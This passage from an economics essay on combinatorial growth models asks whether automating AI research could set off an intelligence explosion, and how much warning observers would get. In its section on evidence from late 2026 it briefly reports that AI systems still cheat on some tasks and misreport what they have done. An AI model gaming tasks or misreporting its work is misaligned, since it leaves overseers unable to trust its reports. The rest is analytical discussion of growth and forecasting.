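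Weitzman's brake avoids this problem because it adjusts automatically. When the number of combinations doubles and the research budget stays the same, spending on each combination halves, and so does its chance of success.

### What would make growth accelerate again?

In Weitzman's model, having more ideas to combine would not speed up growth, because there are already too many combinations to test. Spending a larger share of output on research would raise the growth rate, but could not keep raising it, since the share can't exceed 100 per cent. With a constant workforce, growth would keep accelerating only if tests kept getting cheaper or more likely to succeed.

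A lasting improvement in the speed of research would have less effect in Jones's model, raising growth only temporarily. Long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, so that number would have to grow at an ever faster rate for growth to keep accelerating. Growth could also accelerate if assessing some ingredients made it much easier to assess the next ones, or if the distribution of productivity turned out to have a fatter tail than Jones assumes.

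In Agrawal and colleagues' model, long-run growth depends on whether the power to search stays above zero. A single new tool would produce a burst of discoveries that fades as knowledge becomes more complex, but a series of tools that kept pace with that complexity would make growth accelerate indefinitely. AI might supply such tools, and it might also make tests cheaper or add to the number of researchers.

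The models also differ on what happens if population stops growing. Weitzman's model predicts that growth will continue at a constant rate. In the other two, growth gradually fades unless an ever larger share of people do research, which can't go on forever. The United States has had to keep doubling its research effort to sustain growth, which is evidence for the second prediction.

### Does the brake replace the original explanation?

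Adding a brake on growth makes the combinatorial account consistent with the past 150 years, but combination explains little about why growth is steady. Jones observes that combinatorics plays "essentially no formal role" in setting Weitzman's growth rate. In the model of Agrawal and colleagues, the formula for long-run growth is the same as in a standard growth model without combinations.

Combination matters more in Jones's own model, where growth would fade without it, but even there the pace depends on the number of researchers. Growth is steady in that model because people can assess only so many new ingredients a year. The rarity of good recipes would not be enough to keep growth steady under the TAP equation. If the number of ingredients became infinite in finite time, productivity that rose only with the square root of that number would become infinite too.

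Combination may still be necessary for modern growth even if it doesn't set the rate. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke down patented anti-allergic drugs into functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its properties. Between 1990 and 2010, 79 per cent of new drugs were new combinations of groups that earlier drugs had used, and only 13 per cent introduced a new group. When Teng removed recombination from a model based on these data, growth fell by 80 per cent in the short run and to zero in the long run. The high share of recombinations is observed directly, but the long-run result depends on the assumption that new groups become harder to find over time. Anti-allergic drugs are also a small part of the economy.

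The models differ in how they can explain the plateau and the acceleration. Weitzman's model and Agrawal and colleagues' model both allow an early period in which extra combinations speed up growth, so they could keep the original explanation of the takeoff. Jones's model ties growth to the number of researchers from the start, so an acceleration would have to come from population or a larger share of people doing research.

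Even in Weitzman's model, growth might have become steady too early. In Tsur and Zemel's version, the cost of finding a new idea falls as the number of possible combinations grows, but never below a fixed minimum. Suppose people combine ideas in pairs, and spending more on a pair raises its chance of success along an exponential curve towards a ceiling of 1 per cent. With 200 ideas, a new one costs about 39 per cent more than the minimum. With 1,000 ideas, it costs only 5 per cent more, and further combinations barely lower the cost.

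Ancient Mesopotamia probably already had more kinds of tool than that. If the ceiling on the share of pairs that can succeed was 1 per cent, combinations stopped being scarce long before the industrial revolution, and the acceleration must have come from something else, such as more people or better science. If the ceiling was one pair in a million, combinations stay scarce until there are about 10 million ideas, which could put the change in modern times. Nobody has measured this success rate, so we can't use the model to date the change.

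## Would AI bring a second takeoff?

The basic TAP equation has one plateau followed by one explosion, with no second plateau from which growth could take off again. In the equation, AI is just another item in a stock that was already exploding. Fitting the equation to the industrial revolution therefore doesn't give us a prediction about AI.

The equation could produce a second takeoff if we restarted it with a small stock of AI techniques, but the same reasoning predicts an explosion in every field where techniques combine, and that hasn't happened. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate.

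Anyone who predicts that AI would bring a second takeoff has to explain what stopped growth from accelerating after the industrial revolution, and why AI would remove that obstacle. There are two main possibilities. People may have had too many combinations to test, in which case AI could help by searching them faster. Or higher output may have stopped increasing the number of people who could have ideas, in which case AI could have the ideas instead.

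### Could AI search the combinations?

In Weitzman's model, growth is steady because there are far more combinations than anyone can afford to test. AI could make testing much cheaper, but even after a very large saving, the stock of ideas would soon grow until there were again too many combinations to test. Suppose researchers can test a million times as many combinations as before. If they only combine pairs, they can test all the combinations from a stock of ideas 1,000 times larger. If they combine groups of four, the stock can be only about 32 times larger. If groups can be of any size, it can contain only 20 more ideas, because each new idea doubles the number of groups.

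The economist Phil Trammell gives an extreme example in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A large AI model consists of trillions of numbers set during training. Even if there were only 10 trillion of them and each could only be 0 or 1, storing every possible version of the model would take an enormous structure. A beam of light that set out across it at the Big Bang would have covered only a tiny fraction of the distance by now.

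AI would therefore have to be good at choosing what to test, and there is some evidence that it is. Cunningham and colleagues report that when the AI company Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research, models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. But in the search model of Agrawal and colleagues, growth keeps accelerating only if search tools keep pace with the growth of knowledge. The most obvious way they could do so is if AI keeps improving itself.

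### Could AI replace the missing researchers?

In Kremer's loop, more ideas lead to more people, who then have more ideas. Davidson's 2021 report added a loop in which AI systems take the place of people. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* illustrates this with a simplified version of a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

In Clancy's example, technology advances in steps, and each step takes twice as much research as the one before. If people do all the research and their number doubles every century, each step takes a century. Suppose instead that robots do the research, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many. The next step needs twice the work but has ten times the workers, so it takes a fifth as long. If the first step takes 100 years, the next ones take 20 years, 4 years and less than a year. But if each step less than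 doubled the number of robots, progress would slow down.

The result is very different if some tasks always need people. Suppose the human population grows by 0.7 per cent a year and robots take over 2.3 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. The number of people available for each remaining task then grows by about 3 per cent a year and doubles in 23 years, so each step takes 23 years. The pace is the same whether robots do 1 per cent of the tasks or 99 per cent. Growth accelerates only if robots can do every task, or if extra output from their tasks can make up for less output from people's tasks.

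However, Clancy assumes that automation advances at a fixed pace. If better AI also speeds up automation, growth can accelerate even though some tasks always need people. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) models this by assuming that each 1 per cent improvement in AI shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage. Faster progress then frees people for the remaining tasks more quickly. In this model, how quickly automation responds to progress matters more than whether AI research is fully automated.

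### The equation for AI research

An intelligence explosion, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term, is an acceleration in which AI makes years of AI progress happen in months or less. The paper's authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They mainly consider an explosion that comes from better software alone, because new software can go into use almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years. Their equation is

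dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by how little computing a given level of performance requires. E is research effort, λ is how strongly progress responds to more effort, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find.

If AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same computers. Chan and colleagues assume that E is then proportional to A, which gives

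dA/dt = c · A^(1 + e), where e = λ − β

This equation has the same form as the one for combinations, dM/dt = c · M^k, with k = 1 + e. If e is positive, progress accelerates and A becomes infinite in finite time. If e is zero, growth is exponential, and if e is negative, growth slows down.

The returns ratio, r = λ/β, expresses the same condition. If research effort doubles, software quality eventually rises by a factor of 2^r. When r is above 1, quality more than doubles, which is more than enough to double research effort again. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39 and e is 0.39.

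They also use an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. The table shows what different returns ratios would imply given this estimate and β = 1.01.

| Returns ratio r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 121% | never |
| 1 | 100% | never |
| 1.39 | 76% | 19 months |
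| 2.09 | 47% | 8 months |

At the central estimate, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues don't expect progress to become literally infinite, since r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Even on their estimate, progress accelerates much more gently than in the TAP equation. Each time software quality doubles, the time left until blow-up shrinks to 76 per cent of what it was. In the TAP equation, each doubling shrinks it to a half when people combine pairs, and to an eighth when most growth comes from combining groups of four.

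The dates are less reliable than the ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which is odd if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli's model doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. When effort and quality have both grown steadily, the data are enough to estimate the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. If λ is 1 and the ratio is still 1.39, the blow-up comes after about 26 months instead of 19.

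Automation would also cause a jump in research effort before any feedback. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that an AI needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. Whether growth then keeps accelerating depends on r, because a single jump, however large, isn't enough to sustain acceleration.

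### How good are the estimates?

The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. For each field, they compared growth in the number of published papers, a stand-in for research effort, with estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient.

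The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so their data are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown. The figure of 1.39 comes from averaging λ and β across the three fields, and Chan and colleagues give no interval for it.

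Counting papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, and some software improvements only help on large computers, so the estimates may attribute to software some progress that depended on more computing. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

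Ho and Whitfill also suggest measuring effort directly from OpenAI's spending and staff. Their figures imply that spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. If computing gets two thirds of the weight, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software became about three times as efficient each year. That implies a ratio of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both effort and efficiency triple every year, which makes the ratio exactly 1.

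Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that a single measure of quality combines. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans eventually limit progress, while if only capability improves, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both.

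To estimate capability, Tadepalli used the length of tasks, in skilled human working time, that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. This length has doubled every four to seven months. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45 (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22), while the estimate of efficiency returns is only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

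### Bottlenecks in AI research

Tadepalli's model counts the computing that AI researchers run on, but not the computing they need for experiments or for training new models. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where computing accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows. Adding researchers then brings only a third of the usual benefit, so r must be divided by three. That would reduce 1.39 to 0.46 and put all of their central estimates below 1. If experiments are strictly necessary, fixed computing prevents an explosion however high r is.

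Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which researchers can only partly make up for a lack of computing power. With one choice of numbers, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The acceleration would be finite, but it would still fit a year of progress into about 12 days.

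Nobody knows how severe this bottleneck is. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might get better at this.

Trammell raises the different problem that some work has to happen in sequence. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once depends on tools for dividing up and coordinating their work. If those tools improve at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the limit makes no difference. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve too slowly,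 automation speeds up growth, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. We can't tell from standard estimates of r which of these would happen, because research effort has never grown as fast as an AI workforce could.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already speeds up research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They estimate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive after a gain of some 16 points, or about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is self-reported. But the gain per point has been rising, so it could cross the threshold without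 any change in how research works.

### Would the whole economy accelerate?

The main economic argument for explosive growth starts from increasing returns to scale. If doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, then doing so while also improving technology more than doubles it. An economy can build more machines as it gets richer, but since the demographic transition, it hasn't produced more workers. If AI could do all the work, the economy could also build more workers as it got richer. Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* discusses a review in which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined this argument.

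For example, suppose an economy's machines and AI workers are worth 2.5 years of output. It invests a quarter of its output in new ones, and 6 per cent of the existing ones wear out each year. The stock then grows by 0.25/2.5 − 0.06, or 4 per cent a year. If better technology doubles what the same stock can produce, growth rises to 14 per cent. In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers eventually brings growth back down. If machines can do the work of people, growth instead keeps accelerating as technology improves. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find a dramatic effect on growth across a range of models when machines can make more machines, even if research isn't automated.

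This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In an interview titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu reject the idea of an intelligence explosion but expect the economy to end up doubling every year or two. These views are compatible because a growing economy can build more computers, a shortage of which might otherwise hold back research.

Others expect these feedback loops to reinforce one another. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software alone about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining accelerating progress, better chip designs about 65 per cent, and the production of more chips about 80 per cent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also includes the effect of higher output paying for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software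 research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is less extreme, predicting that AI research could achieve a century of technological progress in under ten years.

The arguments against explosive growth mostly concern the work that AI would not speed up. In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model, AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress. If AI did 90 per cent of the work instantly but people did the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. In biology, for example, progress may depend on slow and expensive experiments.

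AI could also accelerate its own research without doing much for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plausible because AI improves most easily at tasks whose answers it can check quickly, such as coding and mathematics. An explosion in AI research requires AI to be good at improving software, but not at running a hospital. Politics might also slow AI down. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

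These objections are much stronger evidence that growth won't become infinite than that it will stay near 2 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent a year, the level Davidson used in 2021, would double output in less than three years and would count as a second takeoff. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson gave a more than 30 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for such growth by 2100.

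### The evidence in late 2026

AI now does much of the work of building AI. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

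This shows that automation is advancing quickly, but not that the returns ratio is above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same is true of figures for how much AI the laboratories use. More code isn't necessarily more progress, and AI systems still cheat on some tasks and misreport what they have done. GPT-6 failed some research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Progress on benchmarks has been very fast, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development.

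The wider economy shows no sign yet of a takeoff. AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its measured capabilities, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

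These figures are good evidence that explosive economic growth hasn't begun, but weak evidence about whether it will. Both main arguments depend on AI doing nearly all of some kind of work, which it doesn't yet do. An acceleration in AI research could also be well under way before it had much effect on GDP.

Forecasts differ widely. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu put the arrival of human-level AI at 2045 or later. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues report Clark's forecast and also cite an August 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. In that study, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency) would triple by 2029, and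 forecasters with strong track records gave 8 per cent. These forecasts are about different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. If r is below 1, AI could learn to build its own successors without setting off a lasting acceleration.

### Which arguments depend on combination?

The equation for AI research doesn't count combinations, and its estimates conflict with the basic TAP equation. In the TAP equation, a larger stock makes growth faster even if the number of researchers stays the same. This corresponds to a β of −1 if people combine pairs, and −3 if most growth comes from combining groups of four. The central estimate for AI research is +1.01, so with a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate halves each time software quality doubles.

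The conflict remains even though software quality isn't a count of techniques. If quality kept rising without limit as the number of techniques grew, an explosion in that number would make quality explode too, even with a fixed number of researchers. AI software therefore doesn't behave as the TAP equation predicts, although its researchers constantly combine existing techniques.

Weitzman's model does better, with a returns ratio of exactly 1 in its later phase, when research spending limits the number of new ideas (λ = β = 1). At that ratio, fully automating research without adding computers would make growth faster but would not make it keep accelerating.

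Combination may matter more for how long an acceleration could last. Three hundred techniques can be combined in about 10⁹⁰ ways, so AI is unlikely to run out of combinations to try. It could still run out of useful ones, since better combinations may become rarer as fast as the total number grows. We can't infer from the number of combinations how far AI can improve before r falls below 1.

The case for AI taking over the role of researchers doesn't need a combinatorial premise. It fits Kremer's explanation of the past, because AI would restore the link from more output to more ideas, but it doesn't depend on that explanation being right. If growth changed only once, around the industrial revolution, as Garfinkel suspects, we have little historical reason to expect a second takeoff. But the returns ratio comes from data on AI research, so it would be just as informative whatever caused the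 industrial revolution.

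## How much warning would a takeoff give?

Cortês and colleagues write that a TAP curve gives no sign that an explosion is coming, which makes its timing "essentially impossible to predict in advance". This alarms them because they think the equation may also describe the damage that growing economies do to the environment.

Many curves that blow up give much more warning. If the growth rate rises in proportion to a power of the stock, as in Kremer's model, the time left before blow-up is inversely proportional to the current growth rate. The rate is therefore 10 per cent higher than at the start when 91 per cent of the time remains, and twice as high when half remains. With good measurements, an observer could tell that growth was accelerating while a large part of the time was still left. The claim that there is no warning depends on a different version of the equation.

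### Steady growth with an explosion hidden in it

In the two-scale variant of the TAP equation, modifying one thing is far easier than combining several. Each item yields a modified version at a rate of 0.01 per step. Each group of two or more items, whatever its size, yields something new at a rate of only 0.000001:

M(t+1) = M(t) + 0.01·M(t) + 0.000001·(2^M − M − 1)

The bracket is the number of groups. Two items form a single group, so at the start combinations add one part in 20,000 to growth, and the stock grows by almost exactly 1 per cent per step. But each new item roughly doubles the number of groups. Around step 210, when there are about 17 items, combinations begin to produce as much as modifications, and the stock explodes within about ten more steps.

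Cortês and colleagues say that growth in the exponential phase is so close to exactly exponential that it gives essentially no warning of what follows. We can check this by calculating the growth rate at each stage. The table uses continuous time.

| Items | Growth added by combinations | Growth per step | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005% | 1.00% | 215 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.01% | 54 |
| 12 | 3% | 1.03% | 36 |
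| 14 | 12% | 1.12% | 22 |
| 16 | 41% | 1.41% | 11 |
| 18 | 146% | 2.46% | 4 |

Growth does rise before the takeoff, but only slightly and late. At 14 items, when nine tenths of the time has passed, it has risen from 1.00 to 1.12 per cent. If each step is a year and growth varies independently from year to year by about 2 percentage points, it would take more than 1,000 years of data to be fairly sure of so small a rise in average growth, and only 22 years would be left.

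By the time the stock reaches 14, combinations have produced only about 0.2 items on average. If items came in whole numbers, there would be a more than 80 per cent chance that nobody had yet seen a combination succeed.

The model makes the questionable assumption that a group of ten succeeds as often as a pair. Dropping it can delay the blow-up significantly, although Cortês and colleagues report otherwise. If each extra member makes success 100 times less likely, the blow-up comes after about 640 steps rather than 215. But the lead time hardly changes, with about 22 steps still left when combinations add 12 per cent to growth.

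A limit on the size of groups matters much more. Suppose people can combine at most k things, and that groups of k produce nearly all the combinations. If combinations add a fraction x to the growth rate, the time left is

ln(1 + 1/x) / (0.01·(k − 1))

| Growth added by combinations | Steps left: pairs only | Steps left: up to four items | Steps left: any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 154 | 54 |
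| 12% | 223 | 74 | 22 |
| 100% | 69 | 23 | 6 |

With the same year-to-year variation, about 16 years of data would be enough to confirm that growth had doubled from 1 to 2 per cent. That confirmation would come half a century before the blow-up if people combine only pairs, but too late if they combine groups of any size. The "no warning" result therefore holds for the equation Cortês and colleagues studied, but not for versions like the one Koppl and colleagues fitted to world output, which stops at groups of four.

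### The same growth rate can imply very different dates

It is easier to notice that growth is accelerating than to predict when it will explode, because the time left depends on both the current growth rate and k, where the stock's yearly increase is proportional to the stock raised to the power k. A world economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be 11 years from the explosion if k were 4, 33 years if it were 2, and 67 years if it were 1.5.

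Estimating k requires knowing how much the growth rate changes as the stock grows, so the current growth rate alone is not enough. When k is 1.39, the central estimate for AI research, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by only 31 per cent.

A change that small is hard to measure precisely. Suppose AI capability is doubling every 4.5 months, and observers can measure its growth rate to within about 15 per cent before and after one doubling. If k is really 1.39, their estimates of k would typically fall between 1.08 and 1.70. An estimate of 1.08 would put the blow-up almost seven years away, and 1.70 would put it nine months away.

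Li and colleagues work out how this uncertainty affects a forecast. They spread probability over one published interval for the returns ratio in AI research, 0.73 to 2.09. This gives a 74 per cent chance that the ratio is above 1, in which case AI progress explodes. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because a ratio only just above 1 can delay the explosion almost indefinitely. They chose the probabilities to illustrate the mathematics, not to make a forecast.

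### When improvements arrive at random

In the models so far, growth is smooth. Li and colleagues instead suppose that AI improves in separate steps that come at random times. Each step multiplies capability by the same factor, and the higher the capability, the shorter the expected wait for the next step.

Randomness doesn't affect whether there is an explosion, which still depends on whether the returns ratio is above 1, but it can change the date a great deal. Using the central estimates for AI research, and assuming that each improvement doubles capability, the expected time to blow-up is 19 months, and the middle 90 per cent of outcomes run from about 10 to 32 months.

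The uncertainty about the time left stays in proportion to the time left. The standard deviation is 7 months when 19 months remain on average, and 7 days when 19 days remain. After each doubling, progress follows the same pattern as before, but 31 per cent faster. In the TAP equation, by contrast, luck matters less as the stock grows.

A calendar date is therefore a poor guide to when to prepare. Li and colleagues suggest watching the current doubling time instead. In the version with doublings, the expected time left before takeoff is 4.2 times the current doubling time, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the actual time is less than 2.1 times. If a precaution takes a year to put in place and has to be ready with 95 per cent probability, work on it must start while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. They use a doubling time of 4.5 months, so if AI already did all the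 research, a precaution started now would have less than a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time.

This assumes the observer knows that progress is accelerating. Li and colleagues also ask how long it would take to find out, and they make the task as easy as they can. The observer sees every improvement when it happens, and knows the initial pace and how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong in either case.

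| Size of each improvement | Observations needed | Share of expected time left | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 60% | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 33% | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 9% | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 1% | 0.3 months |

If each improvement doubles AI's capability, the observer needs nine observations, by which time AI is 512 times as capable and progress is about 11 times as fast. Smaller improvements give earlier warning. Each provides less evidence, but when improvements are one-eighth the size, the observer needs only about four times as many and sees them all in roughly half the time.

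Real observers would be worse off. Li and colleagues think, but haven't proved, that observers who didn't know the initial pace would need about 1.6 times as many observations. With doublings that would mean about 14 observations, leaving only 2 per cent of the expected time. If observers also didn't know how fast the acceleration might be, no fixed number of observations would be enough, since a sufficiently slow acceleration looks like a steady pace. The error rates are for a single decision, so anyone who repeated the test after every improvement would raise more false alarms.

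Progress also tends to come in bursts, which the model leaves out. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied 6.8 million attempts at 6,700 tasks in nine areas, from superconductors and AI to Formula 1 racing. New records usually came close together, separated by long stretches without any. The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one was likely to take. A run of quick improvements is therefore a reasonable basis for expecting another improvement soon, but it is much weaker evidence of a lasting acceleration than it would be if the waits between records were independent of each other.

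In other respects the test is too pessimistic, because its observer sees only the dates of improvements. Someone inside an AI company can also see how each one was made, including whether AI did the work. Li and colleagues' model leaves out limits on computing and data, and nobody knows how large a typical improvement is. The lead times in the table therefore show how much the warning depends on the size of improvements, and aren't estimates of how much warning anyone will get.

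Delays could give people more time. In another version of the model, an improvement helps with research only after a fixed delay, such as the months it takes to train and release a new system. Capability then never becomes infinite in finite time, however short the delay, because AI's contribution to research during each delay comes from earlier systems with finite abilities, so progress in that period is finite too.

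This removes the infinity, but progress still accelerates. With a three-month delay and the central estimates, the total number of capability doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If capability had doubled 10 times by some date, it would have doubled about 20 times six months later and 40 times six months after that.

### What people noticed at the time

The economists who lived through the industrial revolution knew about the new machines but did not expect income per head to keep rising for generations. The historian E. A. Wrigley pointed out that Adam Smith, Malthus and David Ricardo all expected growth to end in a stationary state, because land was limited.

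Even with the figures, which weren't available at the time, they would have had little reason to change their minds. By Broadberry's estimates, British income per head rose by about 25 per cent in the second half of the eighteenth century, compared with the roughly 10 per cent it would have risen at the rate of the previous half-century. The difference is small when spread over fifty years, and income had grown faster than that in the late seventeenth century before slowing again. Anyone who knew this history would reasonably have expected the new growth to fade too.

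Nobody was compiling national income figures in 1800, so this is only weak evidence that a takeoff can't be detected early. Today's forecasters have much better data, and their track record shows how well they have used it.

Todd (2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) compared AI forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much progress.

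For example, most forecasters expected AI to be able to complete three-hour tasks with an 80 per cent success rate by the end of 2026. It could do so by April. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

The forecasters had evidence that AI had been improving faster since 2024, but Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a sensible response to a short record, but such forecasts will be too low if the faster trend continues. The observer in Li and colleagues' test faces the same problem, with too few observations to tell the two possibilities apart yet.

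These errors don't show that progress was accelerating throughout the period, because steady progress at the faster rate would have produced many of the same misses. The forecasts are also related, so a single mistake about the trend could account for most of the misses. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### The jump in mathematics

Forecasters were most surprised by progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

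According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day in October. It solved 63 per cent of them completely and special cases of another 27 per cent. Ninety were among the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. The Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, was solved on 20 November 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that only a few years earlier, people had mocked leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. In the middle of 2025 the models were matching the best high-school students.

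Many mathematicians were astonished. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens recalls thinking one of the October results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another, in the solutions to two very different problems. This is a clear case of invention by recombination, but we can't tell from one example how much of the progress came from recombination.

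A jump like this can happen even if ability doesn't accelerate. Suppose the difficulty of open problems follows a bell curve, and AI's ability rises steadily by one standard deviation a year. The share of problems it can solve might then be 0.1, 2, 16 and 50 per cent in four successive years. Anyone counting solved problems would see a plateau and then a takeoff, just as steady exponential growth looks like a takeoff on a linear graph. Todd admits to a related mistake with test scores. On the appropriate scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large as one from 10 to 20 per cent, so slow early gains can reflect a lot of progress.

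There was some warning, but it was hard to interpret. AI scored 40 per cent on FrontierMath about nine months before it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But FrontierMath problems have known answers, and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving them and having new ideas.

### Would direct indicators give earlier warning?

A takeoff shows up late in total output, which averages fast-changing activities with everything else. In Britain in the first half of the eighteenth century, output per industrial worker grew more than four times as fast as before, while income per head grew no faster than its average over the previous four centuries. Someone tracking industry could have seen a change about fifty years before it appeared in income per head.

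We know to look at industry only because we know what happened next. Growth in output per farm worker slowed over the same century, so an observer tracking that indicator would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

For AI, the obvious candidates for early indicators are the length of tasks it can complete and how much AI research it does. Both have moved well ahead of GDP. Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that, by mid-August 2026, its coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a human employee worked. They point out that this doesn't measure how much useful research the agents contribute, and OpenAI notes in the report that computing power had also increased and that human direction still mattered.

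These indicators can show that automation is under way before it affects the economy. It is harder to tell whether automation will set off a lasting acceleration. An important sign would be a shrinking doubling time, but this takes a long time to detect because there are few observations. If task length doubled every 4.5 months, nine doublings would take more than three years.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that observers could get an answer sooner by tracking many small improvements instead of a few large ones. AI companies are best placed to do this because they can see the results of individual experiments that never become public. Cunningham and colleagues' measure of how much each gain in AI capability speeds up research could also show that progress was close to sustaining its own acceleration before the results showed any acceleration.

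Adding more indicators won't necessarily help. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tested this by using 1.74 million product records to predict when the best available electronic components would make a large advance on any of 204 measures, such as memory speed. One model used only the history of past advances. Another added 20 indicators of the state of the market, including competition between manufacturers and the number of new products.

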